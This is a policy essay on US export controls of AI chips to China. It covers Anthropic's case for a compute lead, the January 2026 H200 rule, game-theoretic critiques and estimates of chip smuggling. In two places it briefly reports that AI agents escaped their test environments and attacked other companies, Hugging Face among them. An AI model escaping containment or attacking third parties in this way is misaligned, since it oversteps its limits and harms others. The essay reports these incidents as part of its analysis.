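Developers put such savings into better models, so Amodei still expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips. He expected it to arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. He wrote that a company can hide purchases on that scale, but can hardly hide $10 billion or $100 billion worth. The controls could therefore fail to stop a company like DeepSeek and still keep China from getting millions of chips.

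Amodei argues that if China gets the chips, both countries will have such systems, and China may pull ahead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses. If it doesn't, only the United States and its allies will have them, at least for a while. Since AI systems can help build better ones, he writes, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He says he wants to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny anyone the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But the controls can't separate these uses very well, because chips kept out of China can't be used for medical research there either.

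Anthropic's *2028* (2026) turns this into a programme, arguing that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it ended chip smuggling and stopped Chinese laboratories from renting chips abroad or training their models on the outputs of American ones. The lead would then reinforce itself, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms. The paper's most concrete example is Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without help. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

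The paper also claims that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Chinese laboratories also often release open-weight models, from which users can strip any safeguards. This is decent evidence about misuse but much weaker evidence about losing control of a model, and the incidents that alarmed the industry in the summer of 2026 happened at American companies. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into targets including Hugging Face, another AI company.

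Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls. It competes with Chinese developers for customers and buys the same scarce chips they want. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, while its chief executive proposed rules for everyone in it. This interest does not make the argument for controls wrong. Nvidia's interest in selling chips is at least as large, so the most prominent advocates on each side of the dispute stand to gain from the policy they recommend.

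Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a narrower case for denial. It proposes that governments track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, to keep AI that could help build weapons away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Between great powers, it relies on deterrence. It predicts that rivals would sabotage a state that bids for AI dominance, which would make the commanding lead Amodei describes dangerous to pursue.

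### From a lead to caution

Amodei's 2025 essay does not claim that the leader would slow down, but Anthropic later did. Its 2026 paper argues that when Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. According to the paper, a large lead relieves both pressures and gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules.

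Much of the pressure on an American company, however, comes from other American companies. A developer two years ahead of its rivals in Shanghai may be only a few weeks ahead of one in San Francisco, which can take its customers and investors. Karpf blames the present danger on a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share and cash. Amodei himself writes of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". A wider lead over China would not change that race. It would give governments more freedom to regulate, but the federal government has so far settled for commitments that are only morally binding.

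By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had concluded that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he thought that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.
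2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who can check and report but cannot order anyone to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need government support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he went further and outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. Such a law would bind the leader, but so far a company has only outlined it.

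Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. But if a rival does not slow down, each year of delay shortens the lead by a year. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, so the slowdown Amodei wants would use up all of it. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American laboratories' actual lead in November 2026 at six to nine months, which is shorter than even a one-year slowdown. Amodei therefore wants to maintain export controls even while the United States negotiates with China over safety. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) likewise makes reciprocal Chinese restraint a condition of any American slowdown.

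In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the lead that matters is in compute, where he estimates an American advantage of about nine to one. By pacing he means running AI research below full speed, for instance by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because researchers cannot do all of their work in parallel. On those estimates, research speed grows roughly as the square root of compute, so the American laboratory could give up about 70 per cent of its research compute and still keep pace with its Chinese counterpart.

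If that is right, a country with a large compute lead can slow down without falling behind, and chip controls help make the slowdown possible. But the first laboratory to cap its research alone would fall behind its domestic rivals, so someone has to impose the cap on all of them. Parrack also warns that the lead is illusory if China can steal model weights or copy algorithmic secrets, and he doesn't think the laboratories are on course to stop a state from doing so.

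A shift in Amodei's position makes the argument for seeking a lead harder to sustain. In 2025 he thought a temporary lead might last because AI would help to build better AI. In 2026 he wrote that developers should pursue that process very carefully, if at all. A lead is therefore most valuable just when pressing on is most dangerous, and a government that had spent years building the lead would find it very hard to stop. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

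### The argument from dependence

Supporters of managed sale argue that changing suppliers is difficult. Developers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips, using Nvidia's programming platform, so a laboratory that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its code. If Chinese laboratories can buy Nvidia's older products, many will put off the move. Huawei then loses the revenue and experience it would have gained from serving them, while Nvidia earns money to spend on its next design. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in a television interview in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

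Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note the research firm published on 2 December 2026, traces the disagreement to a forecast about AI. Anthropic and many others who favour tight controls believe that AI may soon build its successors without human help, and that whoever builds such a system first could gain a decisive advantage. A compute lead matters most in the months before that point. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until the board asked him to resign in November 2026, treats such self-improvement as one more step in normal development. If he is right, a few months' lead matters little, and it makes more sense to worry about whose chips the world will use in ten years.

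Selling chips to keep China dependent works only if China stays dependent after learning the purpose. A Chinese official who hears that Washington wants leverage over Chinese laboratories has a good reason to fund Huawei, whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell. Laboratories can plainly import chips while the state builds up its own industry. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that American chips would make a "huge" difference and dismissed the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency, though he wanted the chips and so had good reason to say this. The United States can use its leverage only by stopping sales, which would confirm that Beijing was right to prepare.

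### The H200 rule, condition by condition

The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the most detailed attempt at managed sale so far. BIS reviews applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case if the exporter certifies that a list of conditions is met. Otherwise, it applies a presumption of denial.

To fall under the performance ceiling, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The memory limit closes the gap that Nvidia had exploited with the H20, but the ceiling is still high. Nvidia's H200, which has the processing power of an H100 but faster memory, has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that the rule names, is just under both limits, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed them.

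The volume cap limits the total computing power of a product shipped to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the total shipped to American customers. BIS counts American shipments from the first one to the date of the export application. If Americans had bought a million H200s, China could have 500,000, enough for about fifteen simultaneous ninety-day training runs of 10^26 operations each. The cap allows nothing for a chip sold only in China, and the product must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so an exporter can't use this route for another chip made for China, like the H20.

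Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order for their advanced chips or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. This answers part of the Institute for Progress's objection that every H200 for China displaces a better chip. But the capacity clause covers only foundries, and the think tank's calculation depended on memory. Only the more general promise about delays would cover a memory shortage.

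An independent laboratory must then test a sample from each shipment. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the buyer or the seller. It confirms the chip's processing power, memory and link speed, but does not examine any AI model.

The customer checks are more elaborate. The buyer cannot be a military or intelligence body or use the chips for weapons, and it must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to any undisclosed user without BIS's permission. This condition comes closest to regulating AI itself, but it restricts who can receive a model, and none of the conditions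 requires safety testing.

The 25 per cent charge is not in the rule. Chatham House calls it a tariff, which fits because chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan must enter the United States before they can go to China. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, and the chips must be tested there. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax the chips when they arrive.

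Sales followed for a short time. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in its third quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping them, and it included no further licensed sales in its forecast. Beijing had been discouraging purchases to build up its own suppliers. Ten months after the rule, managed sale had produced some revenue and given Chinese developers a useful batch of chips, but not the steady orders that dependence requires.

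### The dispute inside the administration

The cabinet also split over the two strategies. Lutnick's Commerce Department runs the controls, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for stricter enforcement. According to Rhodium Group, their disagreement became most acute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American AI compute. Reports in November 2026 alleged that Commerce had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had delayed an Entity List designation for months despite pressure from Bessent and others. Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November, after the reports appeared.

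By then Bessent had largely taken over the policy. BIS issued the November rule on remote access, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. The rule appeared days before President Trump left to meet President Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent was also chosen to lead the American side of the AI dialogue with China, according to the Center for American Progress, which urged both governments to use the talks to discuss slowing AI development. So the cabinet member most associated with tightening the controls was also the one best placed to trade them away in negotiations with China.

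Rhodium Group compares where the two paths might lead. On the transactional path, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American AI compute through the large US cloud providers. On the enforcement path, the administration and Congress restrict remote access, act against smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The measure is the ratio between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms. Enforcement doubles it from 6 to 12 in 2027, while on the transactional path it peaks at 7 that year. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production:

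| Path | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 | 3 |
| Enforcement | 17 | 5 |

If the argument from dependence is entirely right, enforcement drives China into fast growth and the transactional path prevents it. Even then, these figures put the ratio in 2030 at 5 under either policy. On any milder assumption, enforcement leaves the larger gap. The case for selling therefore has to rest on something the ratio leaves out, such as revenue, less Chinese retaliation, or what happens after 2030, when a China with its own chip industry would no longer care what BIS decides.

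An operator that rents out chips can cut a customer off, and the transactional path keeps that advantage. But Rhodium thinks either path requires first closing the smuggling and unregulated rental routes, because a Chinese company that can get compute through them doesn't need a monitored source. It expects US policy to muddle along between the two paths, with fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives keeping the White House from committing to either.

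### The worst of both worlds

In April 2026, Chatham House said inconsistent US policy was already producing the "worst of both worlds". The Trump administration had relaxed controls on the H200 while Congress was working on the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that AI chips stay where they are supposed to be. Firms and governments in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan factories years ahead and could not tell which policy would last. Each reversal also weakens what the previous policy was meant to achieve. A few quarters of sales are not enough to make China dependent on US chips, but they are enough to put tens of thousands of those chips in Chinese data centres.

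The think tank's larger objection, which applies to both strategies, is that presidents of both parties have treated chips as a prize to withhold or bargain with, even as controlling chips gives them less control over AI. Demand has made smuggling lucrative. Developers are also getting more out of the hardware they have. DeepSeek's savings, for example, came from better memory management and synthetic data. A country's economic benefit from AI depends increasingly on how widely it uses the technology, and smaller models on ordinary chips are often enough for that. The think tank would prefer governments to combine several controls, including compute thresholds for training, limits on access to running models, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud.

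Amodei and Chatham House draw opposite lessons from DeepSeek, and each is partly right. The side with more chips can use better algorithms too, so they don't remove its advantage at the frontier, which is what a competitor cares about. But better algorithms do undermine any attempt to keep a particular capability out of China, a goal supporters often use to justify the controls.

### Whether a tradable control can be a safety rule

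If the United States had restricted the H20 because of what Chinese developers might build with it, allowing sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds did nothing to reduce that danger. A regulator that has closed an unsafe reactor does not let it reopen in return for a share of the electricity revenue. By that comparison, an export control that the government will lift for money is a commercial instrument, even if its stated purpose is security.

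In arms control, however, states routinely give up one restriction or weapon in exchange for another, and the result can be safer for both. A chip control would have served a safety purpose if it were traded for the mutual pacing agreement that Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein propose, but not if it were traded for soybean purchases or rare earths. Chinese negotiators would also need to know which kind of bargain was on offer, since a laboratory has little reason to accept inspections if its government expects to get the same chips next year in a tariff deal.

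Even on good terms, trading chips for a promise to slow down would be risky for the US, because China could break the promise within weeks and the chips would keep working for years. A safer deal would expand access gradually, or rent it, and make each step depend on something inspectors had verified. Amodei would avoid the problem by keeping the controls in place during negotiations, though this would leave the US with less to offer.

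In the January rule, BIS required an independent laboratory, a list of remote users and a limit on who may receive trained weights. It could also have drafted a requirement that buyers test their models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders check the results, though enforcing that inside China would be far harder than measuring a chip's memory bandwidth in the United States.

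## The case that chip controls feed a race and weaken cooperation

Critics of the chip controls argue that denying China chips makes both countries race harder and leaves less room for agreement on AI safety. Their argument doesn't depend on the controls failing, because controls that worked well might do more harm by giving Chinese officials more to fear. Many of these critics also want to restrain dangerous AI, but they doubt that the United States can use chips to get ahead of China now and later persuade China to accept control over those chips as the basis of a common safety regime.

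### The security dilemma

Their argument applies an old idea from international relations. No authority above states protects them, so each has to look after its own security. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, points out that the steps a state takes to protect itself tend to make other states less secure. A government that sees new tanks across the border buys its own, and both countries end up poorer and no safer, even if neither wants a war.

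According to Jervis, the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI chips, because the same cluster of H100s can train a model that repairs software or one that breaks into it, and nobody can tell which from the purchase order. Withholding chips is just as ambiguous, since an American official who feared a Chinese attack could draft the same licence requirement as one who wanted permanent dominance. BIS has justified its rules both by China's military ambitions and by the value of American leadership in AI, so Chinese officials can find support for either reading.

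### How denial looks from Beijing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing to AGI if the wish to get there before others is the main reason for its decisions about frontier AI. Such a state has two priorities: to avoid anything that slows its own developers, and to slow its rivals' developers. Chip controls serve the second priority. A Chinese official who sees them alongside purely voluntary rules for American companies cannot rule out that the United States is racing, and may think it prudent to assume that it is. Racing could then become self-fulfilling, because each side's preparations give the other a reason to prepare.

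The Cairo Review's mid-2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the idea of governing AI through compute changed as it entered American policy. Early proponents wanted to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, but in 2021 and 2022 they increasingly focused on China, and the export rules followed. The essay also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

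A government that suspects its rival of racing will probably suspect the rival's safety proposals too. For example, if American negotiators offered to freeze both countries' training compute at current levels, the freeze would make permanent a large American lead that export controls had helped create. An equal ceiling would avoid that, but the United States would have to give up most of its advantage, and Congress seems unlikely to agree.

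Chinese diplomats have voiced this suspicion in public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, who told the Security Council in July 2023 that "a certain developed country" was seeking "technological hegemony" and building "exclusive small clubs". Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, finds that China endorses general principles of responsible AI but warns against frameworks that might contain its progress. The United States rejects strict international caps on frontier models because it expects authoritarian rivals to ignore them, and backs chip controls instead. Each government fears that a binding limit would hold it back more than its rival.

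Speeches at the United Nations are weak evidence of what officials privately believe. China would probably complain about hegemony even if it only wanted cheaper access to Nvidia's chips. But an American negotiator has to deal with the complaint whether or not it is sincere, and the existing rules make the complaint easy to defend.

### Weaponised interdependence

The controls work only while China depends on American technology, and using them gives China a reason to end that dependence. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why such power exists and how a government can use it up. Global networks for payments, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub and suitable institutions at home can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut a rival off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

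Their main cases are bank messaging and the internet. The United States and its allies have read the records of SWIFT, the network banks use to arrange transfers, and have also cut countries off from it. On the internet, American agencies gathered vast amounts of information from companies and cables on US territory, but the government had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. Oil has so many sellers that no single point controls the market. Edward Fishman, writing in Foreign Affairs, puts the threshold for such control close to monopoly. Nvidia meets it with more than 85 per cent of the AI chip market, but so does China, which refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. In 2025 China used that position to make Washington narrow some proposed export restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence*.

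States that fear exclusion from a network may withdraw from it, turn it against the stronger state or build a new one. Farrell and Newman argue that states stay only as long as the benefits outweigh the harms, and each use of a chokepoint increases the harm they expect from staying. Farrell and Newman think the United States would most plausibly lose a network altogether if its allies defected, because allies control, or could build, many of the other hubs.

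Farrell and Newman's distinction between the panopticon and chokepoint effects, though not written about AI chips, exposes a problem for anyone who wants the controls to grow into a restraint regime. Such a regime depends most on the panopticon effect, because inspectors have to know who holds large clusters and what they train on them. Denying access to chips uses the chokepoint effect. A Chinese laboratory that gives up on Nvidia and trains on Huawei's chips no longer appears in any American exporter's records, and no American cloud company can see how much compute it uses. By cutting laboratories off now, the US government may lose sight of the ones it would most want to watch later. BIS has had difficulty inspecting even licensed buyers in China, so the loss is smaller than it sounds. Still, a customer list and an occasional site visit provide some information, and the first phases of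 Belfield's proposed agreement would build on roughly that.

### The effect on regulation at home

Abiri mainly examines how talk of a race affects domestic law. He calls the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won "Regulation Sacrifice". American politicians state this belief openly. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. OpenAI told the federal government that state rules could undermine national security.

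Abiri finds a narrower version of this in China, where the government's July 2023 measures on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket requirement for advance licensing but kept the security assessments and content rules. The Communist Party therefore gave up some control over the speed of development but almost none over speech.

The Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true: the lead lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by being first outweighs the danger of deploying in a hurry. Abiri disputes all three. Against the first, he cites a ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. That is a fair reason to doubt that leads are permanent, but weaker evidence that they are worthless. American laboratories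 were still some months ahead in November 2026, and Abiri concedes that a year's superiority might justify the sacrifice if it proved decisive.

His evidence does not directly support the case against chip controls. Most of the statements he collects are about China and regulation, not chips, and Cruz could have given the same speech if BIS had never restricted chips. The controls might even weaken Cruz's argument, if Anthropic is right that governments far ahead of China are less afraid to regulate.

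The American record since 2022 gives little support to the critics' claim that denying chips makes a government less willing to regulate AI. The Biden administration tightened the chip controls and also issued an executive order with safety requirements for AI. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and later that year his administration loosened several of the controls. If the critics were right, one would expect the opposite pattern. But two administrations are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differed in many other ways. The critics' account better fits the autumn of 2026, when the government settled for voluntary safety commitments and then tightened the controls.

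### Trust outside China

Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, thinks American policy towards Chinese AI may be a modern example of "beggar-thy-neighbour". The economist Joan Robinson applied the phrase in 1937 to the tariffs and devaluations that governments used during the Depression to protect jobs at home at other countries' expense. Besides chips, the United States has restricted investment in Chinese AI companies and sales of Americans' personal data. Aaronson cannot think of another case where one country has denied another so many of the components needed to make something.

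The comparison with the 1930s is inexact because a devaluation was meant to bring jobs to the country that devalued, whereas a chip control costs Nvidia sales. A World Bank study that Aaronson cites also found that American restrictions had reduced innovation in both countries. A government accepts such losses only if it cares more about its position relative to its rival than about its own income. That is normal in security policy, but other countries can see from these losses that the United States is putting its relative position first.

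Her better argument is that the controls are inconsistent. The United States has kept China from buying advanced chips while letting Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy them, though both are also authoritarian. If the concern were authoritarian use of AI, all three would face the same rule. BIS can correctly answer that only China is a military rival, but then the rule depends on rivalry, not on how a government treats its people or manages its AI models.

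Raj Shekhar, writing for the Washington think tank ORF America, makes a narrower objection. He calls the controls of 2022 to 2024, which mainly targeted China, "understandable", but he objects to the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which limited access to chips and model weights for about 150 countries. These included India, a partner of the United States in the Quad, a security grouping with Japan and Australia. Shekhar also works for India's software industry association, whose members want chips. He feared that countries short of chips would put economic growth first, look for other suppliers and treat safety as a luxury. BIS never enforced the rule, so his prediction was not tested.

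Shekhar proposes that the United States offer chips and technical help to countries that cooperate on AI safety and security. Belfield proposes the same mechanism, conditional access. A critic like Shekhar could therefore support a chip regime with better terms, while the Cairo Review calls for Washington to ease some controls as a step towards talks with China.

### Trust and the gains from racing

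Game theory helps to show where the two sides disagree. Supporters of racing often picture the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs of that kind: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. They then make three changes:

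- They cut mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophes such as losing control of AI or a preventive war.
- They cut racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring dominance.
- They raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because states that cooperate can make AI safer together.

The result is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, and a hunter who doubts his partner will go after a hare instead. Each state now does best by matching the other, whether the other shows restraint or races. This result requires the third change, because with only the first two, a state still does at least as well by racing as by restraint, whatever the other does. The conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being worth a good deal. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers.

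The effect of chip controls is easier to see in a simpler stag hunt. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. The game is symmetric, so they show only one state's payoffs.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 1 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in this state's judgement, that the other will restrain. Its expected payoffs are:

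Restraint: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint and racing are worth the same at *p* = 0.5, so the state restrains only if it thinks the other is at least as likely as not to do the same. Suppose China initially puts that probability at 0.6. Restraint is then worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, so it restrains. If chip controls reduce its trust and lower the estimate to 0.4, restraint is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so it races. Critics argue that the controls can have this effect even if China's aims and the technology stay the same.

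But a state that is short of chips also gains less from racing. Suppose the controls don't affect trust but lower each of China's payoffs from racing by 1. Racing is then worth 1 + *p*, and restraint is better whenever *p* is above zero. Jervis allows for both effects. He argues that states are more likely to cooperate when each expects the other to do so, and when exploiting the other brings little gain.

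The controls could both lower trust and reduce the payoffs from racing. If they reduce those payoffs by an amount *c*, China restrains itself when its trust, *p*, is at least (1 − *c*)/2. If trust fell from 0.6 to 0.4, *c* would have to be at least 0.2 to keep restraint worthwhile, and if trust fell to 0.2, *c* would have to be at least 0.6. The dispute is over which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

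The present controls differ from a well-aimed penalty because China cannot get the chips by restraining itself. In the example, if the controls lowered all four of China's payoffs by 1, the threshold would stay at 0.5 and only the loss of trust would affect its choice. Denying chips discourages racing only to the extent that it hurts a racing state more than a restrained one. It probably does hurt a racing state more, since a country that is not building frontier models has less use for frontier chips, but the difference would be much larger if restraint restored access. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour this kind of enforcement, in which sanctions fall on whoever breaks an agreement.

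The controls may also make racing more attractive to the United States, because they could give it a bigger lead. If they add 0.5 to its payoffs from racing, it restrains only when it is at least 75 per cent confident that China will; if they add 1, it must be certain. Chinese officials can do the same calculation, which gives them another reason to expect the United States to race. Chip controls could therefore make restraint China's best choice and still fail to produce mutual restraint, unless American law or an agreement verified by inspectors also held American developers back.

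### Whether the race came first

Much of the rivalry predates the October 2022 rule. Aaronson starts her chronology in 2015, when China made AI a national priority. That year it also issued Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to replace foreign components, including chips, with domestic ones. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American and allied officials soon began to treat these ambitions as a security problem. The United States had no controls on AI chips at the time, so China could not have been reacting to them.

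The United States then put pressure on individual companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned US firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had violated American sanctions, and ZTE had to halt its main operations until the government lifted the ban about three months later. Farrell and Newman write that the ban appears to have led Beijing to seriously rethink China's reliance on foreign chipmakers. That October, President Xi told the Politburo that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut off its foreign chip supply in 2020.

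China had been pursuing chip self-sufficiency for at least seven years before the October 2022 rule and would almost certainly have continued without it. To that extent, the critics overstate their case. But the ZTE ban is some of their best evidence. It lasted three months and applied to one company, yet it seems to have made China's existing plan to replace foreign chips much more urgent. A far wider and longer embargo could plausibly do the same on a larger scale.

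The 2022 rule could also change the behaviour of Chinese companies, which matters as much as the government's plans. Farrell and Newman note that a state's ability to leave a network depends partly on its independence from the businesses that profit from staying. When a Chinese internet company could buy Nvidia's best chips, it had good reason to do so regardless of the government's industrial plan. Once the rule blocked those purchases, the company's interests moved closer to the state's.

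The effect on AI itself is harder to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after BIS issued the October rule, and the commercial rush that followed would have happened under any export policy, so comparing the years before and after 2022 cannot separate the rule's effect from ChatGPT's.

The critics disagree about whether there was a race by 2025. The Cairo Review essay describes one that had already become a self-fulfilling prophecy. At almost the same time, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that the United States and China were not yet racing to AGI. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many frontier models with open weights. If they were right, nearly three years of chip controls had not been enough to start a race. Their definition of a race is strict,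 and rivalry can do a lot of damage before meeting it, but their observation suggests that any effect of the controls was gradual.

### Whether a weaker China would bargain

Some supporters of the controls think a state with no prospect of catching up has more reason to negotiate. Amodei made this argument in a late-2024 essay that the Cairo Review quotes. He described a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, block its adversaries' access to them and gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to countries that joined. Its isolated rivals would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". In the worked example, this corresponds to cutting China's gains from racing until restraint is its better choice even when trust is very low.

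The Cairo Review replies that great powers don't behave this way, and that China has other options. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise wouldn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state falling behind can steal model weights or sabotage data centres. The controls can lead China to negotiate only if bargaining looks better to Beijing than all of these options, and better than building its own chips and waiting.

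Amodei's version of a deal would also require China to give up competing with the democracies in return for the benefits of AI, which is closer to surrender than to arms control. Salib's warning that China will not accept permanent second place applies to such an offer. China might well accept limits that also bound the United States, but a successful embargo gives Washington less reason to offer them. A government that expects its lead to grow will be tempted to put off negotiations, and so will one that expects to catch up.

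China's willingness to bargain may therefore depend more on how far behind it expects to be in a few years than on how far behind it is today. In Rhodium Group's projections, strict enforcement keeps widening the American advantage in compute until 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but the advantage shrinks after 2027 if production grows fast. A Chinese government that expected slow growth would have good reason to seek a deal early, before its position got worse, while one that expected fast growth would do better to wait.

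## How restricted chips still reach Chinese developers

Most arguments for and against the chip controls assume that they keep Chinese developers short of compute. Those developers have got more by buying chips that American companies redesigned to fall just under the thresholds, buying smuggled chips, and renting chips in other countries. The redesigned chips were legal, and so was most of the renting until November 2026. When BIS has closed one route, some of the demand has moved to another, so a count of smuggled chips alone understates how much gets through.

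### Redesigned chips

For about a year after October 2022, Nvidia's A800 and H800 gave Chinese buyers essentially the processing power that BIS had meant to deny them. The H20 gave them much less for their money. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when BIS began to require a licence. An H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's TPP, so these imports, around 1.5 million chips, were equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s. By comparison, the servers in the largest American smuggling case were worth $2.5 billion and held about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $18 billion would have bought about a million H100-equivalents.

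On these figures, the controls cut the processing power a Chinese company could legally buy per dollar by a factor of 4 to 5, close to the per-dollar ratio of 5.16 that Del Sozzo and colleagues found between the B300 and the H20. The practical loss was smaller for companies that mainly wanted to run models, because the H20 has fast memory, which TPP does not measure.

The same prices help explain why smuggling pays. Epoch AI says smuggled servers can resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Even at double the price, they cost buyers less than half as much as H20s for the same processing power, with far fewer chips to connect. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of restricted AI chips reached China in about three months after BIS stopped H20 exports there in April 2025. Nvidia's new B200 was the most popular of these chips.

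The redesign route has now nearly closed, because the January 2026 rule offers no easier review for chips made only for China. The rule allows exports of the much stronger H200, but few have arrived. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated on 11 November that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China. The revenue Nvidia reported a few days later suggests perhaps twice that number.

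### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Its 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rented elsewhere.

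A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain somewhere and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the flow from both ends. For the supply end, it listed the alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025 that it found in indictments and press investigations:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | US indictment |
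| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 | chips missing in an audit; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | prosecution in Singapore; its chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
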